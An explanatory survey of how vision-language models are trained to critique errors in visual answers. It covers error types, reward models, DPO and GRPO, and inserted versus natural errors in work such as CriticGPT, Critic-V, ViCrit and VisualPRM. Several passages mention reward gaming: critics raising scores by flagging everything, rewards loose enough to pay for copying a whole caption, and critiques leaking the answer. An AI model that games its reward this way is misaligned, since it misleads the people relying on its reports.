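# Training vision-language models to critique perceptual and reasoning errors in visual answers

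## What does a visual critic do, and which errors must it catch?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to read charts, solve geometry problems from diagrams and answer questions about photographs. Many VLMs write out their working step by step, in a chain of thought, before the final answer. A visual critic is a VLM trained to check such work. It receives an image, a question and an answer from another model, the solver, and writes a critique that reports the errors in that answer. One model can also do both jobs and critique its own answer.

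Take a bar chart of a shop's umbrella sales. The bars stand at 20 for January, 30 for February and 80 for April. The question is how many more umbrellas the shop sold in April than in January and February together, and the right answer is 80 − 50 = 30. Here are two solutions that both go wrong:

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January's bar stands at 20. | January's bar stands at 20. |
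| 2 | February's bar stands at 40. | February's bar stands at 30. |
| 3 | 20 + 40 = 60. | 20 + 30 = 60. |
| 4 | April's bar stands at 80, and 80 − 60 = 20. | April's bar stands at 80, and 80 − 60 = 20. |

A critique may contain a verdict, a location, an explanation, or any combination of these. The verdict for both solutions is that the final answer, 20, is wrong. The location of the error is step 2 in Solution A and step 3 in Solution B. The explanation for Solution A is that February's bar ends at 30, not 40, and for Solution B that 20 and 30 add up to 50. With the explanation, a solver can change one number instead of redoing the whole problem, as it would have to with only the verdict.

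*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by requiring the critic to mark each step as correct or incorrect, explain each mark, and then mark the final answer. The idea comes from education research, which finds that detailed comments help students more than a grade alone. Marking the steps separately from the answer matters because a right answer can rest on a wrong step. If Solution A had misadded 20 and 40 as 50, it would have reached the right answer of 30. The annotators found a faulty step in 179 of 1,143 solutions with correct final answers, all written by models from 2024 or earlier.

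### Perceptual errors and reasoning errors

Step 2 of Solution A is a perceptual error, a statement that contradicts the image, such as a wrong count, colour, position or reading. Step 3 of Solution B is a reasoning error, an invalid inference or calculation, which can occur even when the solver has read the image correctly. A critic can catch "20 + 30 = 60" without seeing the chart, but to catch "February's bar stands at 40" it has to read the bar more accurately than the solver did.

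Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, use a finer division. Their benchmark, a fixed collection of test items, holds 1,997 faulty chains of thought, and each contains an error of one of four types:

- In a visual perception error, the solver misreads the image. It confuses the heights of two bars, say, or reads "1.0" as "10".
- In a knowledge deployment error, the solver applies a wrong fact or formula from outside the image. It correctly reads a base of 10 and a height of 6 off a triangle, multiplies them, and gives the area as 60, without the factor of one half.
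- In a question comprehension error, the solver answers something other than the question. Asked to count only the red objects, it counts all of them.
- In a reasoning error, which *MMErroR* defines more narrowly than above, the solver slips in logic or arithmetic on correct readings, as in 3 + 4 + 5 = 11.

Under the two-way division, the missing one half is also a reasoning error, because the solver read the values correctly but drew an invalid inference from them. The miscounted red objects don't fit either category well, because the solver may have counted every object accurately and added correctly but answered the wrong question.

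Knowing the type of error seems to help a solver repair its answer. Shi and colleagues showed several models the faulty chains for 200 of their problems and asked for a fresh answer. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview got 82.5 percent right with the faulty chain alone, 84.0 percent when the prompt also named the faulty step, and 90.5 percent when it named the type of error. The weaker LLaMA-4-Maverick gained much less from the type, rising from 74.0 to 76.5 percent. The benchmark supplied these labels, but a critic would have to identify the type itself, which the best of twelve models did in about two-thirds of cases.

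### Where the boundary blurs

The four error types are easier to tell apart in *MMErroR* than in ordinary answers, because Shi and colleagues designed the benchmark that way. They had GPT-5 write exactly one error into each chain and keep the rest sound. Reviewers then removed chains that were incoherent or mislabelled, or whose error could belong to more than one type. After a further quality check, about a fifth of the original 10,000 chains remained. A solver's own mistakes go through no such screening, and one mistake often leads to others, a pattern the benchmark leaves out.

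In Solution A, the misreading in step 2 carries over into later steps. Step 3, 20 + 40 = 60, is a valid sum, but the shop sold 50 umbrellas in those two months, so steps 3 and 4 are false as statements about the chart. A critic that marks steps by their truth will reject steps 2, 3 and 4, while one that marks them by their logic will reject only step 2. Both practices are defensible, and the test collections differ in what they require. *MMErroR* counts the misreading as the only error and requires the logic after it to be mostly correct. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ask the critic to find every wrong step. Wu and colleagues found in *VISCO* that the models of 2024 overestimated how often an early error carried over into later steps.

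For most purposes, a critic needs to find the misreading, and there is some evidence that misreadings are the most common error. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, collected wrong answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on three sets of visual mathematics problems, and traced 86.9 percent of them to a perceptual error. Once the solver had misread a diagram, its later reasoning rarely corrected the mistake and usually built on it, even when it went back to the image. The percentage needs some caution because another VLM, Claude-Haiku-4.5, traced the errors, so its own misreadings are in the count, and because the result covers only one solver and one subject.

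Some errors look perceptual even though the solver did, in some sense, see what was there. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures edited to contradict common knowledge, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. They asked the model to count something in each picture and, in a separate question, to draw a box around each instance of it. At the default setting, the model drew the right number of boxes for 28.6 percent of the questions but gave the right answer for only 4.2 percent. For the pig, its boxes matched the edited picture, but it answered with the usual number of legs. Ding and colleagues treat this as a third kind of failure, distinct from failures of seeing and thinking, in which the model perceives the evidence but does not use it.

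By the definition above, "the pig has four legs" is a perceptual error because it contradicts the image. This definition is workable for a critic, which normally has the image, the question and the solver's text. From these it can establish that a statement is false, but not what went on inside the solver. Ding and colleagues could tell the failures apart only by asking the solver extra questions. Even tests that probe the solver leave room for doubt. In the benchmark *VRIQ* (2026), a model describes a puzzle in words before solving it, and a judge marks whether the description is correct. *VRIQ* treats these marks as diagnostic signals, not as a causal split between perception and reasoning, partly because a model may already have worked on the problem before it writes its description.

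### Critics, judges and reward models

Several other kinds of model also assess answers, and their names overlap. A judge grades an answer or picks the better of two. Despite its title, *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) is mostly about a judge. It tests how closely the model's scores match GPT-4o's and how closely its rankings of answer pairs match human preferences. A judge that has to choose between two answers will pick one even if both are wrong, and neither a ranking nor a grade shows the solver what to change.

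A reward model gives an answer a single number, which a training program can use as a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that the preferred answer gets the higher one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer answer 1 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would not change it, so one answer's score, taken alone, does not show how good that answer is.

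A process reward model is a limited critic that scores each step, so it can show where an error is but not explain it. VisualPRM, by Wang and colleagues, reads a solution and predicts a plus or a minus after each step. The probability of a plus is the step's score, and the average over all steps is the solution's score. To label the training data, they had a solver continue 16 times from each step and counted the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This tests whether the solver can recover from the step, which is a little different from whether the step is true. For example, after the false step "February's bar stands at 40", a solver might look at the chart again and finish with the correct answer, 30, and the step would be counted as correct.

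Step scores are also hard to interpret. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding the Score* that a low score may reflect a real mistake in reasoning or an unreliable reading of the image by the solver or the scoring model. High scores are open to the same doubt. In one of their examples, VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist in the figure. If the model had been required to write down where it saw the hole, a reader could at least have checked.

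Critics matter for human oversight mainly because readers can check their critiques. People cannot read every answer that a widely used model gives, and careful checking is slow even on a small scale. Wang and colleagues needed 39 person-days to label 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions for the VisualPRM test set, even though the annotators had the correct answers. The first check of the *MMErroR* chains took 20 professors and doctoral students 23 days. A critique that locates and explains an error reduces this work, so the reader of Solution A only has to look at one bar. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, for this reason in 2024. But a critic only helps if it is right often enough. If it misses an error, the reader may trust a bad answer more than before. If it reports an error where there is none (a false alarm), the reader loses time that the critic was supposed to save.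 The critic is also a VLM, so it may misread the same bar that the original model did.

### Three ways to train a critic

A general VLM can produce something like a critique if asked. Researchers repeatedly use three training methods to improve these critiques. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) offers a convenient way to compare the methods by where the training text comes from, what rates it, and how much each piece of text changes the model.

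Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on finished examples. For a critic, an example might consist of the umbrella chart, the question, Solution A and a good critique of that solution. Training adjusts the model to make each successive word of the critique more probable, and all examples count equally. The model learns to imitate these critiques, which a person or a stronger model has to write. It gets no feedback on which of its own critiques would have been bad.

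Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses pairs. One critique of Solution A says that February's bar ends at 30, and the other complains about the sum in step 3. The trainer marks the former as preferred. DPO then raises the probability of the preferred critique and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Write d₊ for the logarithm of the ratio between the preferred critique's probability now and its probability under the reference model, and d₋ for the same quantity for the rejected critique. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

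loss = −log σ(β · (d₊ − d₋)).

The constant β controls how far the model may move from the reference. At the start, both ratios are 1, d₊ and d₋ are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred critique becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the update. DPO was attractive because it needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ratio of probabilities serves as the reward.

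Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts, a rule or another model rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, to predict how much reward to expect. Confusingly, researchers in reinforcement learning call that network the critic, so when *OR Else* (2026) credits GRPO with removing "critic training", this has nothing to do with critiques. GRPO replaces the prediction with an average. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes for each one

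advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of Solution A, and each earns 1 if it names step 2 as the faulty step and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful critique gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training makes the successful critiques more probable and the failed ones less probable, and each success has more weight than each failure because successes are rarer. To keep the model from changing too fast, training limits how much a single update can gain from shifting a word's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference model.

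If all eight critiques fail, every reward equals the mean and the critic learns nothing from comparing them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a critical challenge on difficult questions, and notes that DAPO, a later variant of the method, filters such questions out. For a critic, these would be the questions with errors it never notices, which are the errors it most needs to learn to catch.

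A reward computed by a fixed rule, as here, is called a verifiable reward. It suits verdicts and locations because a program can compare "step 2" with a stored label. Explanations are harder to check. Wu and colleagues graded them in *VISCO* by having GPT-4o compare them with explanations written by people, and a reward built that way would carry over GPT-4o's mistakes. Even the fixed rule works only on solutions where the trainer already knows the error's location.

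## Can a critic learn from errors inserted on purpose?

The easiest way to get an error with a known location is to insert it. A trainer takes a correct answer, changes a detail and records the change. To make Solution A above, for instance, someone could change February's 30 to a 40 in the correct solution. Trainers can then check whether a critique identifies the recorded error, which here is in step 2. They can produce almost any number of errors this way, and two early visual critics, Critic-V and ViCrit, learned from inserted errors. It is less clear whether a critic trained this way will also find natural errors, the ones that solvers make by themselves.

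### CriticGPT and the case for inserted errors

The method comes from CriticGPT, which checked code instead of images. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it. Contractors edited subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, OpenAI asked them to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own notes. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

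Critiques of naturally occurring bugs are hard to rate. Many real answers contain no serious bug, and when one does, a contractor may not notice that a critique has missed it, or may be unable to judge an obscure complaint. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when the code had a known bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on code without inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4, not people, did the scoring in that comparison.

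On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63 percent of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did, but it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include a given real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. This is a problem for anyone who rewards a critic for finding errors, because the critic can raise its score by flagging everything.

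### How Critic-V makes its training data

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, applied the idea to images. They started from existing collections of image questions with correct answers. One image shows a man and his dog at a table, and the question is what makes this dining experience unique. According to the correct answer, the two are sharing a meal at a small table, which is unusual for a dog. Zhang and colleagues turned such items into training data in four steps:

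1. GPT-4o, in its version of October 2024, adds between one and five false details to the answer. In the altered answer, a robot waiter serves a gourmet meal and the dog is a VIP guest.
2. Three models (GLM-4V-9B, GPT-4o mini and MiniCPM-V) look at the image and list whatever seems false in the altered answer.
3. A scoring rule compares each list with the record of inserted details and adds a grade from GPT-4o.
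4. A critique with a higher score and one with a lower score form a pair, the former as the preferred critique and the latter as the rejected one.

The result was 29,012 preference examples, which Zhang and colleagues used to train Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, by DPO.

The scoring rule in step 3 is

score = |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C| + α · (GPT-4o's grade).

Here G is the set of errors GPT-4o inserted, and C is the set the critique names. The fraction is the Jaccard index, the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

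Suppose the answer contains three inserted errors. Critique X names four errors and gets two right. The union has 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 members, so X scores 2/5, or 0.4. Critique Y names twelve errors, including all three inserted ones, so its union has 3 + 12 − 3 = 12 members and it scores 3/12, or 0.25. If the rule counted only the share of inserted errors found, Y would score higher, with three out of three. The Jaccard index discourages nitpicking because each of Y's nine false complaints adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

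The Jaccard index penalises long lists of improbable complaints, but it can still reward adding a complaint that is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose X adds a fifth complaint. If the complaint is right, the score rises from 0.4 to 3/5, a gain of 0.2. If it is wrong, the score falls to 2/6, a loss of about 0.07. Adding the complaint therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-four chance of being right. In general, while there are errors left to find, a critique with k correct complaints and a union of size u gains on average from another complaint if the chance that it is right exceeds k / (k + u + 1). When k is zero, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

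For the second part of the score, GPT-4o grades the critique from 0 to 10, based on whether it missed errors, reported false ones and described them clearly. The supplement to *Critic-V* sets α to 0.1, so this part runs from 0 to 1, like the Jaccard index. Although Zhang and colleagues call it a regularization term, it can easily be large enough to change the order. Y would overtake X if GPT-4o graded it two points higher. In the dining example, one model listed the gourmet meal, the robot waiter and the VIP treatment, and the other two each listed two of these. If these three details are the inserted errors, the complete list has a Jaccard index of 1 and the other two lists tie at 2/3, so GPT-4o's grades determine which of those two ranks higher.

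### What the loss leaves out

Critic-V uses the DPO loss from the previous section, −log σ(β · (d₊ − d₋)). For a preferred critique C₊, the first term is

d₊ = log [π(C₊ | Q, I) / π_ref(C₊ | Q, I)],

where Q is the question, I is the image, and π and π_ref are the probabilities under the model in training and the reference model. The term for the rejected critique, d₋, has the same form.

The critic almost certainly sees the solver's answer during training, although this formula doesn't include it. The supplement suggests that Q is shorthand for the whole prompt. When the critic is in use, its prompt contains the question, then the answer, and then a request for the answer's weaknesses. In the training data, the field labelled "question" averages 182 tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a minimum of 41, which is far longer than a question such as "What is the speed limit on the road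 shown in the image?"

The value of β is less certain. The conference version of the supplement gives 0.1 and describes training that updates all of the model's weights. The preprint gives 1.0 and describes LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. The loss in the previous section's example, which fell from 0.69 to 0.63 with β = 0.1, would fall to 0.22 with β = 1.0. At the lower value, the model has to move much further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

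An answer key also doesn't guarantee good critiques, because DPO only requires one critique in a pair to be better than the other. In one published example, a geometry problem gives an angle of 50°, and the correct solution derives the neighbouring angle on a straight line as 130°. GPT-4o's altered version keeps the 130° and adds nonsense around it. The preferred critique flags the nonsense but also calls the 130° "unfounded". The rejected critique makes the same mistake, so the pair doesn't discourage it, and training makes a critique that contains it more probable. In another example, the altered answer gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour where the sign shows 50. The preferred critique lists the false statements but never mentions 50, so a solver would learn which statements to doubt but not how to correct them.

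Zhang and colleagues judged the finished critic by whether solvers answered better after reading its critiques, not by how many errors it found. Solvers mostly did answer better.

### One wrong phrase in a long caption

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, simplified the task so that a program could grade it without another model. They took detailed human-written image captions, averaging 196 words, and had GPT-4 replace one short phrase in each with something visually similar. In an example given to GPT-4, a video game caption quotes the on-screen text "Instructor Eastwood", which the altered caption changes to "Instructor Westwood". The critic sees the image and the altered caption and has to copy out the wrong phrase. The team made 875,000 altered captions from 384,000 captioned images.

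The reward is

reward = 0.9 · (1 if the phrase matches, otherwise 0) + 0.1 · (1 if the output has the required format, otherwise 0),

and training uses GRPO. This is a verifiable reward in the full sense, because it needs only a comparison of two strings. If a model wrote the 200-word caption itself, no simple rule could grade it. Finding one wrong phrase among 200 words requires about as much looking, since any phrase could be the wrong one, but the result is only a few words long.

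The comparison lets the critic copy extra words from around the wrong phrase without losing the reward. Taken literally, it would also reward a critic that copied the entire caption. The trained models don't seem to have exploited this, since they also did better on a test that requires an exact match.

Training on this task made the models better at other visual tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average score across eight benchmarks covering mathematics, charts and general questions about images rose from 59.8 to 63.2, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 50.6 to 53.0. The 7B model gained most on chart questions, where its score rose from 41.4 to 47.8, although only about a tenth of the training images were charts or other documents.

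The captions alone don't explain these gains. Wang and colleagues also trained both models to write the original captions, using supervised fine-tuning on a similar amount of data. This reduced invented objects in the models' own captions about as much as ViCrit did, but the small model's average on the eight benchmarks fell to 48.4, and the large model's rose only to 60.8. Because this comparison changes both the task and the training method, part of ViCrit's advantage may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from looking for errors. The benchmarks also measure how well the model itself answers questions, so they show that learning to criticize captions can make a model a better solver, but not whether it can find mistakes in a solver's reasoning.

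### Results on ViCrit-Bench

ViCrit-Bench, from the same work, measures error-finding more directly. It contains 607 captioned images. OpenAI's o3 and human annotators corrected the captions, and the annotators then inserted one error into each. There are eight types of error, and the images include photographs, documents, text-heavy scenes, and abstract pictures. The model is told that there is one error, and its answer counts only if it matches the inserted phrase exactly. In June 2025 the best model, o3, found 47.7 percent of the errors, and Gemini-2.5-Pro found 45.2 percent. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

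The table gives the percentage of errors found by the two Qwen2.5-VL models before and after ViCrit training, rounded to whole numbers.

| Type of error | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 30 | 48 | 58 | 60 |
| Colour | 24 | 46 | 36 | 49 |
| Material | 40 | 69 | 58 | 71 |
| Count | 13 | 39 | 26 | 40 |
| Shape | 9 | 38 | 46 | 56 |
| Condition (state, action or expression) | 13 | 32 | 38 | 39 |
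| Spatial relation | 10 | 6 | 28 | 17 |
| Text in the image | 46 | 22 | 54 | 25 |
| All | 22 | 36 | 42 | 43 |

The small model improved a great deal, while the large one hardly improved overall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the inserted errors were too easy for the large model. It did get much better at counts, colours and materials, but its score for noticing wrong text fell from 54 to 25. Most error types had about 80 items, so a change of two or three points means little, but that fall is too large to be chance.

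Wang and colleagues attribute the losses on spatial relations and text to an imbalance in the training data. For text this is a bit puzzling, because they instructed GPT-4 to choose text in the image more often than other things. Another possible explanation is that the training reward is looser than the benchmark. A critic that quotes the erroneous word together with its neighbours gets the full reward in training but fails the benchmark's exact match, and this seems especially likely when the error is in quoted text. Either way, a critic can lose the ability to detect one kind of error while its overall score goes up.

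Among the open models, ViCrit-Bench scores correlate strongly (0.96) with average scores on the eight general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that ViCrit-Bench is a good indicator of general ability and write that the two rankings agree exactly, but one of their own trained models is an exception. After training, the 7B model found 35.6 percent of the errors on ViCrit-Bench, more than the 32.7 percent found by the much larger InternVL2.5-78B, but its general average was almost six points lower. Training on inserted errors seems to improve the score on inserted errors faster than it improves anything else.

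### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

Critic-V's inserted errors are often absurd. In its published examples, one false claim is that a "giant golden octopus" holds up a market sign, and another is that a point in a geometry diagram is a hidden treasure. GPT-4o was instructed to insert one to five "hallucinations", but not to make them plausible. A critic can reject the octopus claim without looking at the picture, but it has to read the chart to reject "February's bar stands at 40". Training on absurd errors may therefore teach a critic more about strange text than about images.

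ViCrit's stricter instructions require the new phrase to be visually similar to the old one, plausible in context and clearly different in meaning. Even so, a phrase written by GPT-4 might stand out from the human prose around it. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues looked for similar giveaways by training classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code, which was difficult for small models. The obvious check for a visual critic would be to hide the image and count how many errors the critic still finds.

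The number of errors is unnatural too. Every altered answer in Critic-V's data has at least one inserted error, and every ViCrit caption has exactly one, so neither critic is trained on answers for which the right critique is that nothing is wrong. Solvers are often right, and a critic trained only on flawed answers may raise false alarms when they are. CriticGPT's training data, by contrast, included some unaltered code. ViCrit's errors also lack knock-on errors like those in Solution A, because the rest of the caption stays the same.

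Inserted errors can be harder or easier than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe than the natural bugs in their test set and harder for people to spot. This is partly because a human reviewer had already caught all of the natural bugs once. Natural errors that nobody has caught may be harder to spot than either kind. In a separate trial, contractors had to choose the correct solution to a difficult programming problem from two written by ChatGPT, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them.

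Much of what CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs carried over to other errors, but not all of it. Reinforcement learning improved it more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It was still useful well beyond its training data. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors who checked the answer found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. When other contractors reviewed flawless-rated answers again without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. About three-quarters of the flags did not lead to a much lower rating.

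*World Models in Words* (2026) measures this more directly for images. It describes a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained by DPO on errors inserted into chains of thought about physical situations. The model was then tested on choosing a valid chain over a faulty one. It chose correctly in 79 percent of cases when the faulty chain contained an inserted error of a kind absent from training, and in 71 percent when it contained a natural error made by the same model before this training. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model's advantage over guessing was a little over a quarter smaller on natural errors. A critic that has to locate natural errors might lose more, because finding an error in one chain is harder than choosing between two. *World Models in Words* explains the gap by saying that inserted errors can be "too clean", while natural ones are more ambiguous and spread over several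 steps.

The developers of these critics treat the problem in different ways. Zhang and colleagues assume that false details can simulate a solver's errors, and they rely on results with live solvers to justify the method. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between inserted and natural errors a key limitation. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, in the hope that the results would look more like a model's usual output, but leave this to later work. *From Denoising to Refining* (2025) raises the same concern about ReDiff, a model that learns to repair captions into which people have inserted factual errors. Because the model may not tend to make such errors itself, learning to repair them is only the first stage of its training. Others train critics on natural errors from the start.

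More realistic insertions may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tried to teach text-only models to correct themselves by training them on inserted mistakes, including mistakes in multiplication. To test whether the insertions were realistic, the researchers collected 100 solutions in which the model had miscalculated and sampled 10,000 inserted errors for each faulty step. Nearly all of the model's own errors appeared in these samples at least once, and many appeared often. The training still failed to produce self-correction. Correcting one's own arithmetic is different from checking another model's reading of an image, so this result may not apply to visual critics. But it suggests that a critic could train on the same mistakes a solver makes and still fail to notice them in the solver's answers.

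## Can a critic learn from the mistakes models make on their own?

Natural errors are easy to collect by letting a solver answer questions, and they are the kind a critic will meet in use. But unlike inserted errors, they come without a record of what went wrong. If a solver answers 20 to the umbrella question, the answer key shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the solver misread February's bar or added badly. Someone or something has to find the error, and may misidentify it. Trainers have obtained labels from further attempts by a solver, from comparisons between good and bad attempts, and from people.

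### Labelling a step by what happens after it

VisualPRM, the process reward model described above, was trained on labels of the first kind, where a step counts as correct if at least one of 16 continuations succeeds. Wang and colleagues took image questions with known answers, had models of the InternVL2.5 family write four solutions to each, and split every solution into at most 12 steps. This produced about 400,000 solutions with two million labelled steps, about a tenth of which were marked as incorrect. People working at the speed of those who labelled the VisualPRM test set would have needed about 2,900 person-days to label these steps.

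The share of continuations that succeed, which is the step's score, measures how likely the solver is to succeed from a given point. That depends on whether the step is true, but also on how hard the rest of the question is and how good the solver is at noticing its own mistakes. If each continuation succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)¹⁶.

If the solver reaches the right answer to the original umbrella question nine times out of ten after the true step "January's bar stands at 20", that step is practically certain to count as correct. If the same chart comes with a much harder question, which the solver gets right from this point only 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 28 percent, so the true step will probably go into the training data as an error. The false step "February's bar stands at 40" can be labeled correct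 because a solver may later repair it. If one continuation in ten succeeds, the false step has an 81 percent chance of counting as correct.

| Step | True? | Success rate of a continuation | Chance of counting as correct if one success is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "January's bar stands at 20", easy question | Yes | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| "January's bar stands at 20", hard question | Yes | 2% | 28% | 4% |
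| "February's bar stands at 40" | No | 10% | 81% | 49% |

The last column shows why a stricter rule doesn't solve the problem. It catches more of the false steps that a solver later repairs, but it rejects nearly every true step on a hard question. Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds and got the best results with the most lenient one. On VisualProcessBench, their human-labelled test set, the model scored 62.0 when a single success was enough and 60.2 when more than a quarter of the continuations had to succeed. (The score balances missed errors against false alarms, and guessing gives 50.)

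One of their published examples comes close to the first kind of mistake. The question asks for the date mentioned in a scanned letter, and the solution begins with a sentence saying that it will proceed in steps. Nothing in that sentence could be wrong, but only one of the 16 continuations reached the right answer. With one more failure, the sentence would have counted as an error. Later in the same solution, a step that reads the date as "11/20" scores 9 out of 16, but the final answer, also "11/20", scores zero. The answer key may give the date in another form, in which case the last label reflects a format mismatch rather than a misreading.

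An alternative is to judge each step by whether it raised or lowered the solver's chances of success. A harmless opening sentence on a hard question would no longer look like an error, because the chances were already poor before it. Wang and colleagues tested this too, and it scored only 55.0. They blame noise in the labels, which is plausible. When the true success rate is 50 percent, a score based on 16 continuations is typically off by about 0.125, and the difference between two such scores by about 0.18, so many steps that changed nothing will seem to have helped or hurt.

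### How much of this data a critic needs

Sampling 16 continuations for each of two million steps takes a lot of compute, and much of the resulting data is redundant. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a later and larger version of the VisualPRM data, with 565,096 solutions and 3.17 million steps. Only 3.6 percent of these steps count as wrong, and fewer than 8 percent of the solutions contain both correct and wrong steps. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open VLM, scored 52.3 on VisualProcessBench before training, 62.9 after training on a random tenth of the data, and 65.1 after training on all of it.

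To choose a better tenth, Li and colleagues ranked the solutions by

value = (p · (1 − p) + 0.05) · R,

where p is the share of steps labelled correct and R is the average score of those steps. The first factor is largest when half the steps are correct and half are wrong, and R is high when the steps labelled correct led to the right answer often and not just once.

Three example solutions, each with six steps, show how the value varies. In the first, four steps are labelled correct, with an average score of 0.6, and two are labelled wrong. Its value is (0.22 + 0.05) · 0.6, or about 0.16. The second has six correct steps with an average score of 0.95, so its value is 0.05 · 0.95, or about 0.05. Its labels are probably accurate, but it contains no errors to learn from. The third has the same four-to-two split as the first, but each of its "correct" steps succeeded in only one of 16 continuations,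 so its value is about 0.02. Li and colleagues argue that successes this rare are often accidental, for instance because the solver corrected itself later, and that such steps affect training in the same way as wrong steps mislabelled as correct.

InternVL2.5-8B trained on the top tenth of this ranking scored 65.5, about the same as with all the data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed the top quarter to match its full-data score. Both parts of the formula contribute. With a quarter of the data, InternVL2.5-8B scored 65.5 using the full formula and 64.7 using solutions chosen only for their mix of correct and wrong steps. Choosing only by R gave 62.8, below the 63.4 from a random quarter. Differences of half a point probably mean little here, since a random twentieth of the data did slightly better than a random tenth. The ranked tenth's 2.6-point advantage over the random tenth is more convincing.

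The ranking mostly avoids doubtful labels rather than correcting them. The doubtful labels include those on correct steps in hard questions, where few continuations succeed. Li and colleagues recognize that low scores include both hard cases and accidental successes, and they too found that stricter thresholds made the critic worse. A critic trained on the chosen subset may therefore see few examples from the questions where solvers most need help.

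### Comparing a good path with a bad one

A plus or minus after each step doesn't explain what went wrong. *MMC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produces written critiques of natural errors without people or a stronger model. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which a solver explores many solutions to one question as branches of a tree. The solver writes several candidates for the next step, each at most 30 tokens long, and finishes the solution several times from each one. A candidate's value is the share of those solutions that reach the right answer. The search continues from the most promising step.

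For the umbrella question, the tree might contain the step "January's bar stands at 20", followed by one branch in which February's bar stands at 30 and another in which it stands at 40. Liu and colleagues pick a path that ends in the right answer. For each path that ends in a wrong one, they find the last step the two share, here the reading for January. They then show the solver what follows on both branches, and it writes a critique of the bad one. Having both branches makes the difference between 30 and 40 easy to spot, so even a seven-billion-parameter model can critique its own mistakes. Comparing two complete, independently written solutions would be harder, and trainers usually give that job to a large model such as GPT-4o.

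Liu and colleagues chose this method partly because they doubted that inserted errors, such as those in Critic-V, prepare a critic for real ones. They also added solutions with correct answers, each paired with the critique "No corrections needed." This gives their critic practice in leaving correct answers alone, which Critic-V and ViCrit don't provide.

The solver then receives each of its wrong solutions with a critique and attempts ten revisions. The critique stays in the data only if at least three revisions reach the right answer. With a critic trained on the filtered data, a solver got 64.8 percent of the questions right on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, compared with 63.3 percent when the critic was trained on unfiltered data.

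This test measures whether a critique is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. If a critique identifies the wrong step as the mistake, but the solver gets the question right on 30 percent of new attempts anyway, the critique has a 62 percent chance of passing. The test also favours critiques that give away the answer, since a solver can copy it. The prompt forbids this, and Liu and colleagues write that their critic doesn't do it, but one of their examples seems to. The solver is asked where a function reaches its local maximum and answers 2, and the critique states that the maximum should be at x = 3, which is the answer. Such a critique is fine if the critic has read the graph. But the model that wrote the training critiques had seen the good branch, and the finished critic has to produce similar corrections without it.

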